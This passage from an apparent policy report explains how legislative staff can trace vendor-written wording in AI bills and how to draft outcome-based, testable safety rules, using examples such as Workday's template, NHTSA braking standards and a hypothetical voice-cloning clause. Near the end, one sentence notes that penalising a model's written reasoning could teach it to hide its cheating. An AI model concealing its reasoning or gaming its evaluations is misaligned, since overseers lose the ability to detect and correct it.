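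The results differ from The Record's list of six states in two places. Pham and colleagues added a bill from Oklahoma, and Connecticut's bill fell below their threshold. One likely reason is that The Record looked for an important line, while the study required ten matching sentences. Connecticut's legislators were also still revising their bill when The Record wrote about it in March 2024, and the version in CNTR (2025), a list of bills from the Brown centre behind the study, dates from 23 April. Connecticut's sponsor is known to have received Workday's template, so a low score doesn't rule out a link.

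The search can't show who copied whom. Three bills matched Workday's template in 2023, before The Record made it public, and Pham and colleagues acknowledge that those bills may have influenced the template. One of the four ALEC matches is from Utah, and ALEC says a Utah law inspired its template, so in that case the template may have been copied from the legislation.

Oklahoma's bill is called the Ethical Artificial Intelligence Act. A Washington bill from December 2023 also has "ethical artificial intelligence" in its title, and an Illinois bill defines the phrase. Oklahoma's sponsor could have copied the phrase from another state without any contact with Workday.

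### Scoring one pair of phrases

Workday's template covered tools "specifically modified to be the controlling factor in making a consequential decision". The Illinois General Assembly's *Automated Decision Tools Act* covers tools "specifically modified to, make, or be a controlling factor in making, consequential decisions".

RapidFuzz, the software that Pham and colleagues used, counts the characters you would have to delete and insert to turn one text into the other. Here it counts 5 deletions ("the", and "a" with the space after it) and 13 insertions (mostly ", make, or"). The phrases have 85 and 93 characters, 178 in total, so the score is (178 − 18) ÷ 178, or about 90 out of 100. The study used a variant that finds the best-matching stretch of equal length inside the bill, which gives about 86. Both scores are above 80, but the bill would need nine more matching sentences to count as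 highly similar.

Changing "controlling" to "substantial" in the Illinois phrase produces a version that scores 91 against the old one, so the software rates this as a smaller change than the one between the template and the bill. But in the earlier warehouse example, whether the law applied probably depended on that one word.

### What text matching gets wrong

A paraphrase can escape the search. A drafter could exempt "software that leaves the last word to a person", which creates much the same loophole as Workday's threshold with almost none of its wording. Researchers have tried to train models to recognise such cases. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) uses 4,721 pairs of legislative passages, which people labelled with five classes of relationship. Paraphrasing is also getting easier, because AI tools can reword a template in seconds. Transformer's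 *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that some lawmakers already use AI to develop proposals.

Shared legal phrases can make unrelated bills look copied. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, searched about 500,000 state bills for reused text and described irrelevant wording as a major limitation of the method, perhaps the main one. Their example is a New Jersey bill about optometrists that opens with "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly", a phrase that can appear in bills on any subject.

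To discount boilerplate, Linder and colleagues lowered the score of any match whose vocabulary resembled that of 1,000 randomly chosen matches. They multiplied the raw score by one minus the average similarity. If two matches both had a raw score of 40, an enacting clause with an average similarity of 0.8 would drop to 8, while an unusual clause about training data with an average similarity of 0.1 would drop only to 36. Pham and colleagues used a simpler rule that required ten matching sentences of at least ten words each.

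That rule would miss a bill that copied only a one-line exemption, even though one line can matter more than ten copied sentences, which might only define ordinary terms. The exemption for chatbots inside other services, for example, could have freed some of the largest companies from a whole law. The rule also leaves out budget bills, so a search using it would probably have missed Missouri's gun-detection money, which was a budget item.

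A bill can get a high score and still have a different effect from the template. Unlike Workday's template, the Illinois bill would have let people sue from 2027 if an employer's tool discriminated against them and caused actual harm.

Pham and colleagues also describe how to find the definitions that deserve the closest reading by mapping which ones refer to others. In the Illinois bill, four of the other seven definitions depend on "automated decision tool", so narrowing that term narrows most of the bill. The map can also reveal circular definitions. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, a "consumer report" comes from a "consumer reporting agency", which is defined as a business that supplies consumer reports. Data brokers have used this circularity to argue that parts of the law don't apply to them.

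Text matching is most useful when staff already have a template. Pham and colleagues compared the federal AI Civil Rights Act with the Lawyers' Committee template and found that the sentences matched almost one to one, except that the Act lacked the template's part on data security. A committee could ask the sponsor why that part was left out. Brown University (2026) has since opened a public portal with a library of AI bills, which should make it easier to find texts to compare.

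### Finding out who wrote the text

The best evidence of authorship is a message with the draft attached. In a case unrelated to AI, Hoodline's *Inbox Bombshell Do No Harm Caught Ghostwriting Florida Anti-Trans Bill* (2026) described emails that Orlando Weekly had reviewed. In November 2025, a lobbyist tied to the advocacy group Do No Harm sent draft bill language to a Florida representative's office. Talking points and a draft opinion article followed in January, and the article later appeared word for word under two legislators' names.

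A public records request may produce emails about a bill's drafting, although some states keep drafting files confidential. A committee member can often ask the sponsor directly for the original file instead. Word-processing files often store their creation date and the name of the account that created them. This information is only a lead, because anyone can remove it, and a legislative aide who pastes a lobbyist's text into a new document will appear as its author.

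Staff should also read every version of the bill in order, because a company's name may appear in the first draft and be gone by the last, as happened in Kansas. A vendor may also have approached legislators before the date listed for its template. The CNTR list dates Workday's template to 7 March 2024, when The Record published it, but Workday had been promoting a common model to legislators for months by then.

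Official documents sometimes identify a bill's author or sponsor. The California State Assembly's *SB 7*, a committee analysis of a bill on automated decisions at work, lists two union organisations as co-sponsors. Written testimony can be more precise, since a company may request exact wording that later appears in an amendment.

Contact between companies and legislative staff is much weaker evidence. Sludge's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) reported that congressional staff visited technology companies in Austin and returned four days before Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published their draft AI law. The draft was 269 pages long, so most of it must have existed before the trip. The visit is a good reason to ask what the companies requested, but it doesn't show that they wrote any of the draft.

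If the bill requires a device, staff can search patent records for the bill's most unusual technical phrase. American patent applications usually stay confidential for 18 months, so the committee should also ask about pending ones. Product brochures are quicker to check and may list the same features as the bill. A matching brochure is good evidence of who gains from the bill, but not of who wrote it.

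### What Google's lobbying filings missed

Lobbying filings help legislators decide whom to question. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) uses five years of lobbying data to identify lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. But filings usually don't record what wording a lobbyist wanted, even when they list the subject, and they can omit a whole campaign.

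Google, which makes the Chrome browser, took no public position on AB 566, a 2025 California privacy bill that would require web browsers to let people automatically tell websites not to share their personal information. But according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially*, the company emailed small-business owners asking them to sign a petition against it. The petition carried the name of the Connected Commerce Council, a lobbying group that Google helps fund. Josh Lowenthal, the bill's author, didn't know about the emails until a reporter asked him.

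Google had registered to lobby on 17 California bills that year but had publicly stated its position on only one. It reported paying almost $100,000 to the California Chamber of Commerce and $2,500 to TechNet, a trade group, both of which opposed AB 566. It reported no payments to the Connected Commerce Council for lobbying the state. These filings show that Google was interested in the bill and had paid some of its opponents, but not that Google was organising a petition against it. They also don't show whether the Chamber spent Google's money on this bill.

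Before the final vote, Lowenthal delayed the bill's effective date until 2027 and added liability protection for browser companies. When The Markup asked who wanted the changes, he said he had taken input from "colleagues and stakeholders". Google stood to gain from both changes, but there is no public evidence that it requested or wrote them. Before voting, a legislator could have asked Lowenthal to name the stakeholders.

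### Questions for a committee

A committee with an hour to spend on a bill can't investigate all of this. It can put a few questions to the sponsor, the companies that support the bill and at least one competitor:

- Who supplied the wording, including the wording of each amendment, and when?
- Which companies could comply today, and what would the others have to change?
- If the committee deleted one adjective, number or exemption, who would lose?
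- What does the author of the wording sell, license or hope to patent that people would need in order to comply?
- What independent test supports the method, who chose the cases, and how often did the method fail?

Competitors often know best which companies could comply with a bill, though they have a stake in the answer. Deleting an adjective from the clause is the quickest check, because it requires no documents and works even if nobody admits to writing the clause.

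An invented clause that names no seller might read: "A school that receives a safety grant shall use a service that scans pupils' messages for signs of self-harm and employs licensed reviewers at all hours." Suppose three companies offer such a service, but only Company A can comply today because its reviewers are licensed counsellors. B and C train their own staff, who have no licences. If the committee deletes "licensed", B and C can compete and A loses its advantage. In this example, the sponsor then says that A suggested the word.

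The committee knows that a vendor wrote the important part of the clause, gains from it and has shut out its rivals. It doesn't know whether licensed reviewers protect pupils better than the alternatives. If the vendor can offer only praise from its customers as evidence, the committee still has reason to suspect that the clause was written for the vendor's benefit.

But suppose a university had given the same messages to licensed and unlicensed reviewers with equal training. Of 100 messages from pupils in real danger, the licensed reviewers missed 4 and the unlicensed reviewers missed 15, and the licensed reviewers raised no more false alarms. Suppose also that B and C could hire licensed reviewers within a few months. These facts would justify keeping the word "licensed" in the bill, even though A wrote it and would probably win the first contracts.

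The committee would still need to ask for evidence that scanning pupils' messages prevents self-harm at all, because the test compared only the reviewers. It would need that evidence even if A promised that it had nothing to do with the clause.

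## How to write a safety rule that admits better methods

A committee that finds a vendor's wording in a bill can often keep the bill's aim and rewrite the clause to allow other methods. Car safety rules, public purchasing law and federal policy on technical standards already contain wording that does this, and much of it would work in an AI bill.

### A stated outcome with a test

OMB Circular A-119, *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, is the White House budget office's policy on technical standards. Under it, federal agencies should prefer performance standards, which specify required results, "where feasible and appropriate". Many standards mix required results with required designs, and agencies choosing among these should pick the one that leaves the most flexibility.

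The federal rule on automatic emergency braking is a good example of such a mixture. By law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) must write car safety standards that are practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires a car to avoid touching a test vehicle or a pedestrian dummy on a track, at speeds of up to 100 km/h. Carmakers decide when the brakes come on and how hard. Two further tests check for false activation, so a car can't pass by braking at everything.

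The rule also requires the system to work at speeds of up to 145 km/h, well above the speeds used in the track tests. Without that requirement, a carmaker could sell a system that switched off just above the tested speeds.

The details of a test can matter as much as the result it requires. Carmakers asked NHTSA to pass any car that succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven, and the agency refused. In a test with ten scenarios, a car that avoids the dummy in 95 per cent of runs has a 60 per cent chance of passing all ten with one run each, and a 96 per cent chance under the five-in-seven rule. For a car that succeeds in only 80 per cent of runs, the chances are 11 and 20 per cent. The carmakers' rule would pass a few more bad cars and fail far fewer good ones. AI models also behave differently from one run to the next, so an AI test needs a rule on how many runs count.

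A stated outcome can also prove too ambitious. In 2024 NHTSA supported its automatic emergency braking rule partly with evidence from one car that could meet the requirements and cost less than average. The carmakers' association replied that even this car collided with the test target in some runs of the hardest test. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to 2031 because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). A road safety group called the delay unnecessary and dangerous (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

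### Accepting equivalent methods

The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) generally forbids public buyers to specify a make, a patent or one company's process in a way that favours that company. Buyers who can't otherwise describe what they need may name a product if they add the words "or equivalent". If they cite a technical standard, they may not reject a bid for departing from it once the bidder proves "by any appropriate means" that its solution is as good.

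A specification can shut out competitors without naming a company. A Belgian network operator asked for sewer pipes made of clay or concrete, which excluded a maker of plastic pipes. According to Beale & Co, a law firm, the EU's highest court ruled that buyers may not require a particular material unless they add "or equivalent" or show that the contract needs it. An AI bill that requires "camera-based" detection likewise excludes companies that use other sensors.

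American federal buyers may ask for a "brand name or equal" product. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Use of brand name or equal purchase descriptions* requires them to list the "salient physical, functional, or performance characteristics" that an equal product needs. The competitor must supply proof that its product is equal, and the official in charge has no duty to look for it.

An equivalence clause usually fails because of that list. If Kansas had written "ZeroEyes or equal" and then listed a patent, customers in 30 states, and 2,000 permutations of firearm as the requirements, no rival would have qualified. The list should describe what the product achieves. Even then, a small company may struggle to pay for proof that its product achieves the same results, and a cautious official may find it safer to approve the well-known brand.

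These purchasing rules bind only public buyers, so a state legislature writing a safety law has to put the equivalence clause in the bill. Circular A-119 offers a model for regulation, under which agencies that cite one standard in a rule should consider accepting other suitable standards as alternative ways to comply.

### Evidence before the duty begins

Legislators can pass a rule now and delay its effect until there is evidence that the product works. California set a patent condition for microstamping and Iowa gave gun-detection companies time to qualify, but neither state required proof that the product worked. A better condition might read: "This section takes effect one year after the department publishes an independent test in which at least two separately owned methods met the standard."

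The department may never publish the test. Between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules, and by 2022 the agency had finished six, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). A company that dislikes the duty would also have reason to dispute every test. The bill can set a deadline and name another body, such as the state auditor, to commission the test if the department misses that deadline.

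Requiring two working methods may be too strict when the harm is severe. NHTSA can set standards that force companies to develop new technology, and a legislature might reasonably do the same based on one good prototype, as long as rivals can legally copy what they need.

### Patent disclosure and licences

That proviso needs a clause on patents. Under Circular A-119, a standard that includes patented technology counts as a voluntary consensus standard only if clear rules govern how the patents are disclosed and licensed. An owner's promise to license should also bind anyone who later buys the patent, or the owner could escape it by selling.

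A bill could delay its safety requirement until everyone who supplied its wording or evidence has disclosed any relevant patents and promised in writing to license them. This wouldn't bind a patent owner who took no part in the bill. A state that wants a predictable price should also negotiate a maximum royalty before it passes the requirement, while it can still refuse the terms.

### Power to update

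A statute can state the aim and let an agency set the test. Under Circular A-119, agencies should review each private standard in their regulations every three to five years, or sooner if safety or new technology requires it. An agency that declines to adopt the latest version should explain why. The private body that wrote the standard can't change the law by revising it, because the agency has to adopt the revision.

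Five years is a long time in AI because tests quickly become too easy for the best models, so an AI statute should probably call for yearly reviews of the test itself. Those reviews would need staff. Legis1 reports that NHTSA's staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. An agency that has lost that many people may leave an old test in force because nobody has time to replace it.

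An agency that can update a safety test can also weaken it. A legislature can let the agency change test cases quickly but require it to take public comment and publish a reason before lowering a pass mark.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Reviews that the law requires often change little. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, covers more than 1,300 reviews by nine agencies. The most common result of a mandatory review was no change, while reviews that agencies chose to do led to action more often. One branch of the Agriculture Department completed 11 mandatory reviews and made no changes as a result. In nine of those cases, it had already amended the rules many times before the ten-year review, so the review came too late to be useful.

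GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2014) reports that more than 90 per cent of 246 completed reviews led agencies to revise, clarify or remove regulatory text. But agencies had planned more than 650 reviews, and the 246 were those on which they had already taken final action, so the figure doesn't show what would happen if every rule came up for review on a fixed date.

An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because the law lapses if they do nothing. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) found that most of the temporary laws it examined in Israel did expire, but its findings challenged the idea that temporary laws lead to better regulation. A law can expire because it failed, because it was no longer needed or because nobody found time to renew it.

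American states that adopted expiry laws had about 27 per cent higher output per person within ten years, according to a study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, which Quandt summarises in the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. So large an effect from a review procedure is hard to believe, and the estimate shrank when the researchers dropped poorly matched states. Quandt's employer, the Cicero Institute, also campaigns for such laws, as its *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* shows. Quandt's more modest conclusion, that an expiry date matters only if legislators might really let the law lapse, is easier to accept.

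Texas puts its state agencies through a serious review before they are due to expire. An agency first evaluates itself, then independent staff analyse its performance and a commission holds public hearings, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). If legislators then fail to act, the agency closes.

Utah put an expiry date on its 2024 AI act, which made some businesses disclose their use of generative AI. The act was due to lapse in May 2025, but that March the state extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the duty, mainly to cases where a customer asks or the conversation is high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. An expiry date lets everyone renegotiate a law, including a vendor that wants its mandate renewed.

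The best compromise is to let a safety rule's required method expire but keep the underlying duty. If legislators run out of time to update the rule, companies no longer have to use a particular detector but must still protect people.

### Pilots with published results

A pilot lets a state try a method before requiring it. Utah's 2024 act created a programme in which companies can test AI products under relaxed rules. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the programme's first agreement, for a mental health chatbot aimed at students, helped shape the state's 2025 law on such chatbots.

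A pilot with one company can bring that company's habits into law as effectively as a template can, even though learning from a real product is sensible. A bill should require the pilot to test at least two methods against a comparison group that uses none of them, and require the state to publish the results even if every method fails. Vendors and schools are most likely to resist the comparison group, because nobody wants to be left without protection. A state can address this by starting schools at different times, in random order, so that those still waiting serve as the comparison group.

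### Rules for evaluators

Evaluators shouldn't profit from the results of their tests. A clause might read: "An evaluator may not sell, or hold a financial interest in, a method it tests or a competing method. The department shall assign evaluators and pay them from a fee on all regulated companies." This prevents companies from competing for lenient verifiers, which some state laws encourage.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules may leave few people eligible, since many AI experts have worked for developers or hold their shares. A waiting period of a year or two after leaving a company is more practical than a lifetime ban. Conflicts of interest are also a concern for the people who write the test. Circular A-119 requires standards bodies to have "no single interest dominating the decision-making", and this is a useful minimum for a state working group too.

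### When nobody can measure the harm

A performance standard needs a reliable measure of harm. Many AI harms have none, but sometimes a substitute is good enough. For a weapons detector, a state can count how many guns the detector finds in test footage. The substitute is useful only if it tracks the harm. A detector could find every gun on film and still raise the alarm too late to help anyone.

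Choosing a substitute also involves judgement. Under Circular A-119, mainly empirical standards for measurement and testing ordinarily need less scrutiny. AI tests rarely deserve that lighter treatment, because someone has to decide which questions to ask a model and which answers count as dangerous.

If no substitute exists, a procedural duty like the one in SB 53 is usually the better choice. The law can require companies to test for a risk, record what they find and report it, without setting a pass mark. Legislators can make it harder for companies to disguise a poor test with good paperwork by requiring them to use a common format, report failed tests as well as successful ones, and report incidents promptly. After a few years, the reports may provide enough evidence to set a pass mark.

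A temporary rule requiring a specific method makes sense when the method is cheap, an inspector can check it easily, its failure would do little damage and people would otherwise go unprotected. Requiring chatbots to show a crisis-line number meets these conditions. Requiring every school to buy gun detectors doesn't, because schools could have spent the money on locks. Requiring AI developers to penalize a model for its written reasoning doesn't either, because the penalty could teach the model to hide its cheating.

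### Rewriting one clause

Suppose a bill aims to stop criminals from using AI copies of customers' voices to get into bank accounts. An imaginary company, Rowan, has supplied the wording. A committee could rewrite it in these stages:

1. **Named detector:** "A bank shall use RowanCheck to detect cloned voices on telephone calls."
2. **Equivalent detector:** "A bank shall use RowanCheck, or another system that detects cloned voices at least as accurately."
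3. **Tested outcome:** "A bank shall prevent callers with cloned voices from entering customers' accounts. In the department's yearly test, its safeguards must stop at least 95 per cent of such callers and turn away at most 1 per cent of genuine customers."
4. **Equivalence:** "A bank whose safeguards the test cannot fairly measure may prove by any appropriate means that they protect customers equally well."
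5. **Review:** "The department shall use newly made voices each year and publish every bank's result. Every two years it shall review both percentages, and it may change them after public comment."
6. **Expiry:** "The test and percentages lapse after five years unless the legislature renews them. The duty to prevent such access, and to report losses, continues."

The second version allows products from Rowan's competitors but still requires every bank to buy a voice detector. Under the third version, a bank could instead call customers back on a registered number or ask them to confirm the call in an app.

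The fourth version helps a bank that has stopped giving account access by telephone. Nobody can use a cloned voice to get into an account there by phone, but without this version the bank would fail the test, because every genuine caller would count as turned away.

Each change has a price:

| Change | Certainty | Administration | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow an equivalent detector | Banks must wait to learn which products count | Staff compare products with RowanCheck | Inspectors can no longer look for one brand |
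| Require a result | A bank can buy a good system and still fail | The department builds and runs a test | Banks may dispute their scores |
| Accept other proof | "Equally well" is open to argument | Staff assess unusual evidence | A persuasive report may hide a weak safeguard |
| Review the test | Pass marks may rise after a bank has invested | New voices, published results and consultations | Officials must show which version applied |
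| Let the test expire | Banks may put off spending near the deadline | Legislators need a report and time to vote | After a lapse, officials must prove each bank did too little |

Moving to a tested result is the most expensive change, and the only one that would show whether the safeguards work. A small state could share the test with its neighbours, but it shouldn't save money by making the test tiny. If the department placed 20 fake calls and required a bank to stop 19, a system that stops 90 per cent of such calls would pass 39 per cent of the time. With 100 calls and a pass mark of 95, it would pass about 6 per cent of the time.

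### Whether companies will choose the weakest method

The main objection to open wording is that companies will pick the cheapest safeguard, and they probably will. If the bill required only "reasonable safeguards", a bank might add one security question and declare itself compliant. Requiring safeguards to pass a minimum test would prevent this. If the cheapest safeguard stops 95 per cent of fake callers and rarely bothers real ones, the bank has done what the legislature asked, and the public has no reason to want a more expensive one.

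The objection still applies where the minimum is too low or a company can avoid it. Banks that rely on the equivalence clause should therefore have to show the same level of protection as everyone else. Testing with new voices each year makes it harder to tune a system to the test, and reports of actual losses would reveal a bank that scores well but still loses money to theft. Publishing the scores also gives banks some reason to exceed the minimum.

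Companies can satisfy a rule that only names a device by installing a poor version of it. By the end of August 2026, carmakers had met a voluntary pledge to fit automatic braking to nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from IIHS, an insurer-funded safety institute. But in November NHTSA reported that current systems still had trouble consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light.
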